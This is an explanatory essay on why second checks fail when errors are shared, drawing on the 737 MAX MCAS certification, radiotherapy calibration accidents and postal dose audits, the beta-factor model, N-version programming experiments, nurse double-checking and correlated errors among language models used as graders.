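AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the FAA conceded it had an incomplete understanding of MCAS because of poor communication with Boeing and within the agency. But a draft FAA review written after the Lion Air crash found no breach of the rules. Two leading House Republicans, quoted in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, also said that the FAA had followed its process, but that some of the assumptions needed re-evaluation. The Committee's Democratic staff, however, concluded that the regulatory system itself was flawed if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months.

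### Four seconds to react

Boeing relied on the pilots to stop MCAS if it activated by mistake. The time they needed was therefore a reference value, which Boeing assumed to be four seconds. The figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three more to react.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds it would move

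0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing believed a pilot could easily overcome. If the original version moved at the same rate, it would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees after 2.2 seconds, before the assumed pilot had responded at all. A slow pilot would have faced no more movement from that activation than a quick one. With the limit at 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser could keep moving for more than nine seconds, so the outcome depended much more on how fast the pilot reacted. Raising one number had made an error in the other more dangerous.

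The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies to support the FAA's figures for pilot response times. The three-second reaction time is decades old, and the review cites guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Airline pilots on routine flights don't expect a fault, unlike test pilots, who know which one is coming and how to respond. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

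Boeing also had a warning from its simulator in November 2012. One pilot, helped by a colleague, countered a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's category for failures likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would react too slowly and rate the failure accordingly.

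Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, in almost the same words before and after it raised the limit. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of sharing these documents with the FAA. The two test results were enough to show that four seconds was not a safe upper bound, though they could not show how often pilots would respond slowly.

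The assumption also affected how closely anyone examined MCAS. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to KNKT's conclusions, quoted by AirInsight, this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

Boeing rated the failure as hazardous in a less common part of the flight range, where its probability was meant to be no more than one in ten million. But Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in that part of the range, so MCAS itself could fail with a probability of up to one in ten thousand. The review team said this was not the industry's standard approach.

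The American accident investigator, the NTSB, found that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced all the alarms that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would trigger. On the Lion Air accident flight, these included a shaking control column and false airspeed and altitude readings. The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which MCAS also activated but the crew landed safely, and found that the three crews responded differently. The safe landing shows that pilots could overcome the fault, as Boeing had argued, but the design depended on almost every crew doing so.

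### One sensor and repeated activation

Each 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and switched sides between flights. The sensors sit outside the fuselage near the nose, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. A Bloomberg analysis cited by the House Committee counted at least 140 cases of sensor damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s.

A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor's data were faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. MCAS did not shut down on either accident flight. The design did not compare the two sensors' readings, which would have been a simple independent check.

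The authority limit capped each activation but not the total. If the sensor kept reading high, MCAS could reset and move the stabiliser again, so two full activations could move it a total of five degrees unless the pilot reversed the first. During a flight in June 2016, a test pilot noticed MCAS counteracting his attempts to trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser so that he did not have to hold the column. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue, and a colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot might try to counteract MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

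At a meeting on 22 June 2016, Boeing decided not to redesign MCAS to deal with false sensor readings. Its engineers and test pilots judged repeated activations no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would return the stabiliser to its previous position each time. An email recorded this reasoning, but the formal certification records did not. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. In simulator tests, the Indonesian investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

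The version of MCAS on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker had safeguards that the 737 MAX's version lacked. It had less power, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and used at least two sensors, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. Boeing's engineers did not consider the 737's MCAS novel, partly because the tanker already had MCAS, so they were relying on experience with the better-protected version.

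### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing employees examined their own company's designs on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans.

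Most aviation authorities delegate in this way, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to the practice in principle. Manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft better than a regulator can. But the regulator still needs to know enough to decide which work to keep for itself.

At first the FAA kept control of the safety assessment for the stabiliser. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA found that a second safety analysis covering MCAS needed corrections and rejected it, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

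Boeing's delegates worked for the same company as the designers and used the same data and assumptions. At least four of them prepared, reviewed, approved or received the documents containing the ten-second result, and the House Committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about it. A delegate had also approved the plan to present MCAS as part of speed trim. But the engineer who asked about a single sensor failure in 2015 was also a delegate, so delegation did not stop people from noticing problems.

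It did make problems harder to raise outside the company. Delegates had to try to resolve questions within Boeing before involving the FAA's experts. They could contact the FAA directly about technical points, but then had to summarise the conversation for Boeing's delegated organisation. The review team also found signs of undue pressure on delegates.

The team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Keeping the safety assessment might not have been enough on its own, because it described the old version, and a reviewer could have checked every line and still approved the wrong limit. The FAA's draft review concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from that document. To find the discrepancy, someone would have had to compare the assessment with Boeing's current requirements or ask the FAA's flight-test staff what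 they had seen. The IAEA's guidance for nuclear plants puts a changed limit through the same assessment as the original, which would have prompted such a comparison.

### The redesign and the 2020 reforms

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. Its summary of the return to service (FAA, 2022) treats the single sensor and the repeated resets as separate safety issues. MCAS now uses both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. Boeing also limited the system's authority so that pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the column. The limit is now tied to what a pilot can physically do, and safety depends less on the pilot's reaction time.

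In December 2020, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. The FAA replied that the report contained unsubstantiated allegations. If the staff were right, Boeing interfered with tests that were supposed to check its own assumption about pilots' reaction time.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the same month. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the safety assessment. It must also approve each delegate a manufacturer appoints. These rules address the missing information about MCAS, the untested four-second assumption and,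 in part, the delegates' lack of independence.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The audit also found that the FAA's oversight did not ensure enough independence for Boeing's delegates. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations.

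Pressure on delegates remained a problem after the reforms. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, the agency alleged that a delegate had found that a 737 MAX did not comply with the standards, and that a Boeing employee had pressed the delegate to approve it anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. Both decisions concerned finished aircraft rather than new designs, so they are poor evidence of whether the FAA would now notice a change like the one to MCAS.

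## Radiotherapy machines: dose calibration and postal audits

Hospital staff themselves measure how much dose each radiotherapy machine delivers per unit of its own output. If they get this reference value wrong, every patient whose treatment relies on it gets the wrong dose. The value is a physical quantity, unlike the limit on MCAS, so an outsider with a separate detector can check it without relying on the hospital's documents.

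### How one error reaches every patient

Most radiotherapy machines are linear accelerators, which aim a beam of X-rays or electrons at a tumour. The machine counts its own output in monitor units and switches the beam off after a set number. To find out how much dose a monitor unit represents, a hospital physicist puts a detector in water and measures the dose under standard conditions, typically with a beam ten centimetres square. Planning software then uses the result for every patient. In simplified form:

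monitor units = prescribed dose / (dose per monitor unit × output factor)

The output factor corrects for the size of the beam, because a narrow beam delivers less dose per monitor unit than a standard one.

Suppose a machine really delivers 1.00 centigray (cGy, a hundredth of a gray, the unit of absorbed dose) per monitor unit in the standard beam, but the physicist measured 0.95. For a prescription of 200 cGy, the software calculates 200 / 0.95 = 210.5 monitor units, and the patient receives 210.5 cGy, or 5.3 percent too much. A patient prescribed 800 cGy receives 842 cGy, which is also 5.3 percent too much. In general:

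delivered dose / prescribed dose = true value / stored value

A stored value that is too low causes overdoses, which can damage healthy tissue, and one that is too high causes underdoses, which may let the tumour survive. An error in dose per monitor unit affects every patient treated with that beam, but an error in one output factor affects only those who need a beam of that size. According to the IAEA's *SSDL Newsletter, No. 70* (2019), experts generally recommend keeping the patient's dose within 5 to 6 percent of the prescription.

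### Toulouse, 2006–2007: a detector too large for the beam

In April 2006 the university hospital in Toulouse, France, began treating patients with stereotactic radiosurgery, in which doctors aim a high dose at a small target in the brain, usually in a single session. Its accelerator, a Brainlab Novalis, could produce beams from 6 to 98 mm square. Brainlab's procedure called for a detector of no more than 0.03 cm³ for some of the calibration measurements. The staff used one of 0.65 cm³, according to a report by IRSN, France's radiation protection institute, *Note de synthèse sur les surexpositions au Centre Hospitalier Universitaire de Toulouse* (2007).

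The sensitive part of this detector was 23.1 mm long. When the beam is narrower than that, some of the sensitive part lies outside it, and the reading averages the full dose inside the beam with the much lower dose beside it. As a rough estimate, a 6 mm beam covers about a quarter of the sensitive length (6 / 23.1 = 0.26), so the reading should be three or four times too low. IRSN found that the staff had underestimated the calibration factors for the smallest beams by a factor of about three. The error shrank as the beams got wider and disappeared at about 36 mm.

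The stored factors were too low, so the software made the exposures too long. Between 11 April 2006 and 18 April 2007 the centre treated 172 patients, 145 of them with the miscalibrated beams. The overdose varied with the size of the target and the beams used. Among 33 patients whose cancer had spread to the brain, it averaged 61 percent and ranged from 6 to 227 percent.

Brainlab discovered the error in April 2007 when it compared calibration files from hospitals that used the same equipment. IGAS and ASN's *Eléments d'analyse et recommandations sur l'accident de radiothérapie survenu au CHU* (2008), an inquiry by France's social affairs inspectorate and its nuclear safety authority, calls the discovery accidental. A Brainlab engineer was on site during the calibration, and the hospital wrongly believed that the company shared responsibility for verifying the measurements. The inquiry concluded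 that each side thought the other had done the checks. A cancer centre in Nantes had just installed the same machine, but the Toulouse team made too little use of the centre's experience.

French law also required outside checks of radiotherapy machines, but the prescribed tests used beams at least 70 mm square. The Toulouse machine was correctly calibrated at that size, so it would have passed.

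The patients' symptoms didn't expose the error either. IRSN's *Accident de radiochirurgie stéréotaxique au Centre Hospitalier Universitaire de Toulouse* (2008) found that the overdoses had injured some patients, especially among the 36 treated for a neurinoma, a benign nerve tumour. Far more of these patients than expected had damage to the nerves of the face or to their hearing. But doctors who followed normal practice would have checked the dose to the brainstem, which showed no significant increase. IRSN thought the high rate of complications would probably have raised the alarm after three to five years. It attributed no deaths to the overdoses.

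Comparing hospitals worked in this case because most of the others had the right values. IRSN also examined the calibration factors for a 4 mm circular beam at every hospital with a Novalis. They ranged from 0.40 to 0.68, a 70 percent difference, because physicists had used detectors of different sizes. The Toulouse value was near the middle of this range, even though the hospital's smallest detector was too wide to measure the beam correctly. A hospital's value can therefore be close to the average and still be wrong. IRSN recommended that hospitals stop using the 4 mm beam until there was a standard way to calibrate it.

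It also recommended that suppliers and hospitals test new machines with beams as small as those used on patients, and that suppliers deliver the planning software with factory data already in it. A physicist who then measured a value a third of the factory's would have a reason to recheck the measurement. The French authorities asked the institute to develop a national protocol for very small beams, and IRSN (2008) describes the survey and measurements the institute carried out for this purpose.

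### CoxHealth, 2004–2009: a periodic check with the same tool

A hospital in Springfield, Missouri, made a similar mistake that lasted about five years. CoxHealth (2010), which runs the hospital, announced in February 2010 that its chief physicist had chosen the wrong detector when calibrating a Brainlab stereotactic system in 2004. Of the 152 patients treated with the system, 76 had received overdoses of more than about 10 percent, with an average overdose of about 50 percent among those 76.

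Staff checked the machine during those years. A hospital executive told the Southeast Missourian, a local newspaper, that the staff had used the same tool as the original physicist and found no problem. Because the periodic checks shared the original measurement's error, they could show that the machine's output was steady, but not that the original measurement was right.

A second physicist attended a training course for the system in September 2009 and then questioned the calibration, which led to the error's discovery. The hospital stopped accepting new patients for the treatment, remeasured the beams and brought in an outside physics group, which helped it determine the values for beams of 1.1 cm and smaller. Another outside expert recalculated the dose for all 152 patients. CoxHealth said it had no reason to investigate earlier because nobody had noticed symptoms of overexposure.

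CoxHealth treated deviations of up to 10 percent as harmless, a looser standard than the 5 to 6 percent that experts generally recommend. Some of the other 76 patients may therefore have received doses that were wrong by the stricter standard. It is also unclear from the hospital's statement whether Brainlab compared the Springfield data in the same way after finding the error at Toulouse in 2007. A successful comparison could have prevented more than two years of overdoses.

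### Dosimeters by post

Since 1969 the IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO) have run a service that checks calibrations by post. It uses small passive detectors called dosimeters, which hospitals can irradiate without special equipment. The IAEA's *Dosimetry Laboratory* web page describes the procedure:

1. The laboratory, near Vienna, sends a hospital dosimeters, a holder and instructions.
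2. The hospital's physicist puts the dosimeters in water under standard conditions and irradiates them to 2 gray, using the hospital's own calibration to set the machine.
3. The hospital posts them back with a record of the dose it believes it gave.
4. The laboratory measures the actual dose, compares it with the stated one and issues a certificate.
5. If the two differ too much, an independent physicist contacts the hospital to look for the cause, and the hospital usually irradiates a second set.

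The current dosimeters are pieces of glass. Radiation frees electrons in the glass, and some of them remain trapped at defects. The glass then glows in proportion to the dose when the laboratory shines ultraviolet light on it. The hospital's calibration determines only the stated dose, and the measured dose comes from the laboratory's own equipment. A damaged detector or a spreadsheet error at the hospital therefore can't affect both figures.

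The limit is 5 percent either way. If a machine's true output were 95 percent of what the hospital believed, the laboratory would measure about 1.9 gray instead of 2, which is at the limit. The tolerance has to allow for the laboratory's own error. According to the IAEA's *SSDL Newsletter, No. 81* (2025), the uncertainty of the glass dosimeters is about 3 percent at roughly 95 percent confidence.

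The IAEA laboratory also has its own measurements checked. Every month, national standards laboratories and selected hospitals irradiate some of its dosimeters to known doses. Across 452 beams between 2017 and 2025, its measured dose was on average 0.3 percent higher than the stated dose.

The largest postal programmes are in North America. IROC Houston, a quality assurance centre for cancer trials at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, checks participating hospitals' machines every year and also applies a 5 percent limit. In 2018 it measured nearly 18,250 beams and monitored more than 2,200 institutions.

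### Failure rates over half a century

In the early years of the IAEA/WHO service, about half of the results were within 5 percent. The share rose to 65–70 percent in the early 1990s and to 96–97 percent by 2019, or about 99 percent after follow-up and repeat tests. The IAEA reported in 2025 that about 95 percent of the roughly 6,000 results since it introduced glass dosimeters in 2017 were within the limit.

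Better equipment and training explain some of this improvement, so it isn't a measure of the audits' effect. In the decade before 2019, 96 percent of regular participants' results were acceptable, compared with 88 percent for hospitals taking part for the first time. Regular participants had the chance to correct earlier errors, but they may also have had more staff and better equipment from the start.

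Some of the remaining errors were large. According to the IAEA, about 1 percent of X-ray beams from accelerators and 3 percent of beams from older cobalt machines were off by more than 20 percent between 2008 and 2018.

Kry, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Remote beam output audits*, combined 210,167 results from four audit services since 2010 and found 1,323, or 0.63 percent, outside the limit. The rate for the IAEA's service was 1.6 percent, well below the failure rates in the IAEA's own records. Their figure is probably lower in part because they rounded results in the hospitals' favour and excluded known mistakes in irradiating the dosimeters.

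Random dosimeter error explains few of the 1,323 failures. Its standard deviation was about 1.5 percent, and with rounding, a result failed only if it was off by at least about 5.5 percent. A correctly calibrated beam would fail only if the error reached about 3.7 standard deviations, which happens roughly once in 4,000 measurements, or about 50 times in 210,167 results. Many of the other failures may have happened because hospitals used the dosimeters incorrectly, but the cause is often unknown because hospitals tend not to report what they found.

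Because each hospital has many beams, the share of hospitals with at least one beam outside the limit is higher than 0.63 percent. Among the institutions that IROC Houston audited, it was 4.5 percent in an average year and 19 percent over about eight years.

Kry and colleagues also studied 29 institutions that had confirmed a calibration error. The causes included broken equipment, wrong worksheet entries and faulty barometers, which physicists use to correct their readings for air pressure. In 12 of the 29 cases, the first audit of the beam had not revealed the error. In eight of those 12, the calibration had been right at first and the error came later. In the other four, the results stayed within the limit, but auditors noticed that they were high or low year after year.

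Results just inside the limit deserve attention because they leave almost no room for other errors in planning or positioning the patient. *Assessment of dose reliability in radiotherapy practices in Türkiye*, a 2025 study of hospitals, found deviations of 4 to 5 percent at 26 percent of centres, all of which would pass a 5 percent test.

### Testing a whole treatment

A postal dosimeter tests one simple beam, but many patients receive intensity-modulated radiotherapy, in which the machine varies the beam's shape and strength to fit the tumour and avoid nearby organs. To test this treatment, IROC Houston sends hospitals a phantom, a plastic model of part of the body with dosimeters and film inside. The hospital scans it, plans a treatment and irradiates it as if it were a patient. Some clinical trials require hospitals to pass such tests before they can enter patients.

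Hospitals fail the head-and-neck phantom test much more often than the postal tests, even though its limits are looser. They irradiated the phantom 1,139 times between 2001 and 2011 and passed 82 percent of the tests, according to *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials*. The pass rate rose from about 69 percent to 91 percent over that period. To pass, the dose had to be within 7 percent and its position within 4 mm. With a 5 percent dose limit, only 69 percent of all the tests would have passed.

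Newer results for proton therapy, which uses beams of protons instead of X-rays, show that performance depends heavily on the part of the body. *Trends and Challenges*, a review published in January 2026, covers 402 tests at 57 institutions between 2009 and 2024:

| Phantom | Tests | Permitted dose (% of planned) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 58 | 95–105 | 97% |
| Head and neck | 65 | 93–107 | 91% |
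| Spine | 37 | 95–105 | 89% |
| Prostate | 75 | 93–107 | 76% |
| Lung | 91 | 92–105 | 63% |
| Liver | 76 | 93–107 | 57% |

The lung and liver move as a patient breathes, which makes them harder to treat accurately. In 51 of the 67 failed lung and liver tests, the dosimeter readings were within the limit and only the pattern of dose on the film was wrong. An audit that relied on dosimeters at a few points would have passed these 51.

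When a phantom test fails, the fault may lie in the machine or in the planning software. In an earlier study of IROC phantoms, researchers recalculated the planned doses with a separate program and compared both the original and recalculated doses with the measurements. *Survey results of 3D‐CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* reports that calculation errors affected 68 percent of the phantoms that failed. They also affected more than a tenth of those that passed, so a pass doesn't prove that the software is right.

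These errors often come from stored parameters that describe the machine's beam. Physicists enter them, and the software uses them in every plan. *Photon beam modeling variations predict errors in IMRT dosimetry audits* examined 337 phantom tests from 2017 to 2019 and linked poor results to parameters that differed from those of other hospitals with the same equipment. Brainlab compared calibration files in a similar way.

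Recalculation can also expose an error before anyone measures a dose. In *Case Study 04* from the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO), a physicist checked a plan with independent software. Knowing how the software treated objects outside the patient's body, the physicist removed the supporting baseplate from the calculation. The two programs then disagreed, which revealed an error of about 15 percent in the planned doses. A subsequent audit found that someone had also entered incorrect calibration values and output factors.

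### Errors that postal audits miss

A standard postal audit would probably have missed the errors at Toulouse and CoxHealth, because it uses the standard beam and both hospitals' errors affected only small beams. IROC Houston's visits to hospitals suggest that small-beam errors are common. In 409 reviews, its staff found errors in the output factors for small beams at 132 institutions, apparently 59 percent of those where they checked these factors, compared with errors in the basic X-ray calibration at 8 percent of institutions. These figures, from the IAEA newsletter, include errors much smaller than the one at Toulouse.

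Auditors have responded by making the tests more realistic. The IAEA has developed methods for checking small beams and complete treatments, which national audit services can adopt. Researchers also test the phantoms. In *IROC phantoms accurately detect MLC delivery errors*, Edward, Pollard‐Larkin and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced shifts of up to 2 mm in the metal leaves that shape the beam to see whether the phantom results would change.

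Postal audits are also slow and infrequent. The IAEA says regular participants usually wait four to six months from application to result, although urgent requests are faster. An error that arises just after an annual audit can affect patients for a year before the next one, so hospitals still need frequent checks of their own.

### Who pays and who must take part

The IAEA provides its audits free to member states, mainly for hospitals in low- and middle-income countries. Participation is voluntary, and the results are confidential and not meant for regulators. This gives hospitals less reason to hide bad results, but the IAEA cannot stop a hospital with a bad result from treating patients. International safety standards require independent audits, yet the IAEA/WHO service reaches only about 300 hospitals a year, while the IAEA counts more than 7,600 radiotherapy centres worldwide. National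 and regional services cover many of the rest, though in 2019 the IAEA still considered the total capacity insufficient.

The US National Cancer Institute has funded IROC Houston and its predecessor since 1968, because trial results are hard to interpret if hospitals deliver different doses. Hospitals in those trials must take part in the annual audit. Radiation Dosimetry Services, another large American service, audits hospitals on request. CoxHealth said in 2010 that neither Missouri nor any federal agency required it even to report the overdoses.

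Australia's government set up its own audit service in 2011 after two incidents in which patients received wrong doses. Hospitals must take part to receive funding, according to ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society. Kry and colleagues found no Australian results that were off by more than 5 percent, though the service supplied only 1,779 of the results they studied. In a survey of 39 countries with audit services, 21 ran audits in response to government regulations.

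## How much a second check adds when errors are shared

A second check adds a lot when its misses are unrelated to those of the first, and very little when both tend to miss the same errors. Postal audits of radiotherapy machines are close to the first case. CoxHealth's periodic checks were close to the second because they reused the unsuitable detector. Most checks fall in between, and engineers have a simple model for estimating how much they add.

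### The beta-factor model

Suppose two people check the same stored values, and each misses one error in 100. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each person's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a misprint in a document they both consult. The shared misses alone let through 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one error in 1,000. The other misses are still independent, and they coincide with a probability of 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. Together:

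βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 900

Here p is the probability that one check misses an error, and β, the beta factor, is the share of those misses that have a shared cause. The second check makes the result about nine times better than a single check, while independence would have made it a hundred times better. The result depends heavily on β:

| Share of misses with a shared cause (β) | Errors that both checks miss |
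|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 20% | 1 in 480 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

A third person who consults the same document barely helps, because the misprint misleads all three. Three independent checks would all miss one error in a million, but with β at 10 percent they miss 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 925 for two checks. Removing half of the shared causes helps more, since two checks would then miss only about 1 in 1,700.

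Engineers developed the model for hardware. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand splits a component's failure rate into an independent part and a part due to shared causes, and defines β as the second part divided by the total. A shared cause has two elements. The root cause explains why one component failed, and the coupling factor explains why the others failed too. In the example above, the misprint is the root cause and the common document is the coupling factor. Giving the second person a different document would remove the coupling even if nobody found the misprint.

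IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic and programmable systems, has a checklist for estimating β, with about 40 yes-or-no questions about factors such as physical separation, differences in design and staff training. According to Rausand, the answers give a β of 0.5 to 5 percent for the electronics that make decisions, and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for equipment such as valves.

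Values of β from real plants can be higher. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of 11 to 20 percent, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7 percent in the industry's data handbook. For shutdown valves, they suggested 12 percent instead of 5 percent. If each of two valves failed one time in 100, that change would more than double the estimated chance of both failing, from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 780. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment, so an average β may fit a particular plant badly.

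The model assumes that a shared cause defeats every component at once, so it cannot describe a fault that affects only two of three components. It also keeps the total failure rate fixed. If an engineer lowers β to reflect better separation, the formula treats the shared failures that were removed as independent ones, when they should disappear along with their cause.

The model is also difficult to apply to people or software because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that out of every 100 errors, 98 are so easy that nobody misses them, and each checker has a one-in-two chance of missing each of the other two. Each checker then misses one error in 100 overall. Even if the checkers never speak and use different documents, both will miss 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.5 errors in 100, or 1 in 200. Their misses overlap because the same errors are hard for both, not because a single event affects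 both, so separating the checkers does not make those errors easier to find.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers hoped to make systems more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the output is chosen by vote. They estimated reliability by assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested that assumption. Nancy Leveson, the second author, later analysed the Milstar loss.

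Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

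Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, joint failures would have occurred on only about 126 cases, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested for only one of these angles. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so teaching the students in different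 places had not prevented shared errors.

Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average of 700 failures per million cases for a single program and 40 for a majority vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in about one case per million. The beta-factor model predicts roughly the observed rate with β at 6 percent.

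Knight and Leveson replied mainly to Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. These critics argued that the students in the experiment had programmed casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA team had not tested for independence.

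Knight and Leveson chose which criticisms to quote, but new data supported them. A group led by NASA's Langley Research Center ran 20 programs on 921,000 cases and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This result is more persuasive than the argument about method, because the NASA programmers had worked in much the same way as UCLA's, and one of the critics belonged to the NASA-led group.

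Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of its programs make the same error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a system that must keep running, but some systems can stop safely. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and a lasting difference between them disconnected the system. When two signalling programs around Gothenburg disagreed, the signals turned red. In such systems, wrong answers go undetected only if they match, so Joseph's objection matters more for checking than for voting.

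The FAA in effect requires critical aircraft systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is far longer than anyone can test. Butler and Finelli therefore concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in software this critical, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to take it for granted.

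### Nurses checking doses

In many hospitals a second nurse checks a drug dose before the patient receives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works through the order and the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. It is "primed" if the first nurse reveals part of the answer, as the training captain at Milan did when he said the take-off weight aloud.

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' charts to find errors. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses and gave step-by-step instructions. The nurses did an independent check for only 36 of these doses, or 1 percent. They did a primed check for 92.5 percent, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

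| Double-checking | Errors per 100 doses, with a double-check | Errors per 100 doses, without |
|---|---|---|
| Required by policy | 72 | 71 |
| Optional | 29 | 37 |

The counts are high because they include departures from preparation instructions and hospital procedures as well as wrong drugs and doses. The second check made no significant difference to the number of errors or their potential severity where policy required it. Where it was optional, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower with a second check, after adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and conditions. Nurses may have asked for help when something seemed doubtful, which is when a second check is most useful, but those who asked may also have been more careful in other ways.

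These results fit the idea that priming makes the second nurse repeat the first one's mistake, but they do not prove it. The nurses made only 43 independent checks in the whole study, too few to show whether independence would have reduced errors.

Other research does not settle the question. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies, three of good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often staff did the checks. In the one simulated trial, most pairs of nurses missed the planted errors, though pairs who double-checked found them more often (7 of 21) than pairs who did not (2 of 22).

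The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, accepted that good studies are scarce but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should still use independent checks selectively. Getting staff to do them properly may be the harder part. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check.

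### One language model checking another

Developers often use one language model to review or grade the output of another. Two models from different companies may look like independent checkers, but they may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure this. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

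| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the HELM questions, when two models were both wrong, comparing their answers would have revealed no problem 60 percent of the time. Treating agreement as confirmation is therefore risky. The 60 percent is not a value for β, which also counts the questions that only one model gets wrong.

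Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors. So did pairs of accurate models, even when different companies had built them. In the beta-factor model, p falls as models improve, but β may rise and cancel part of the benefit of a second model. When Kim and colleagues used single models to grade others, the graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

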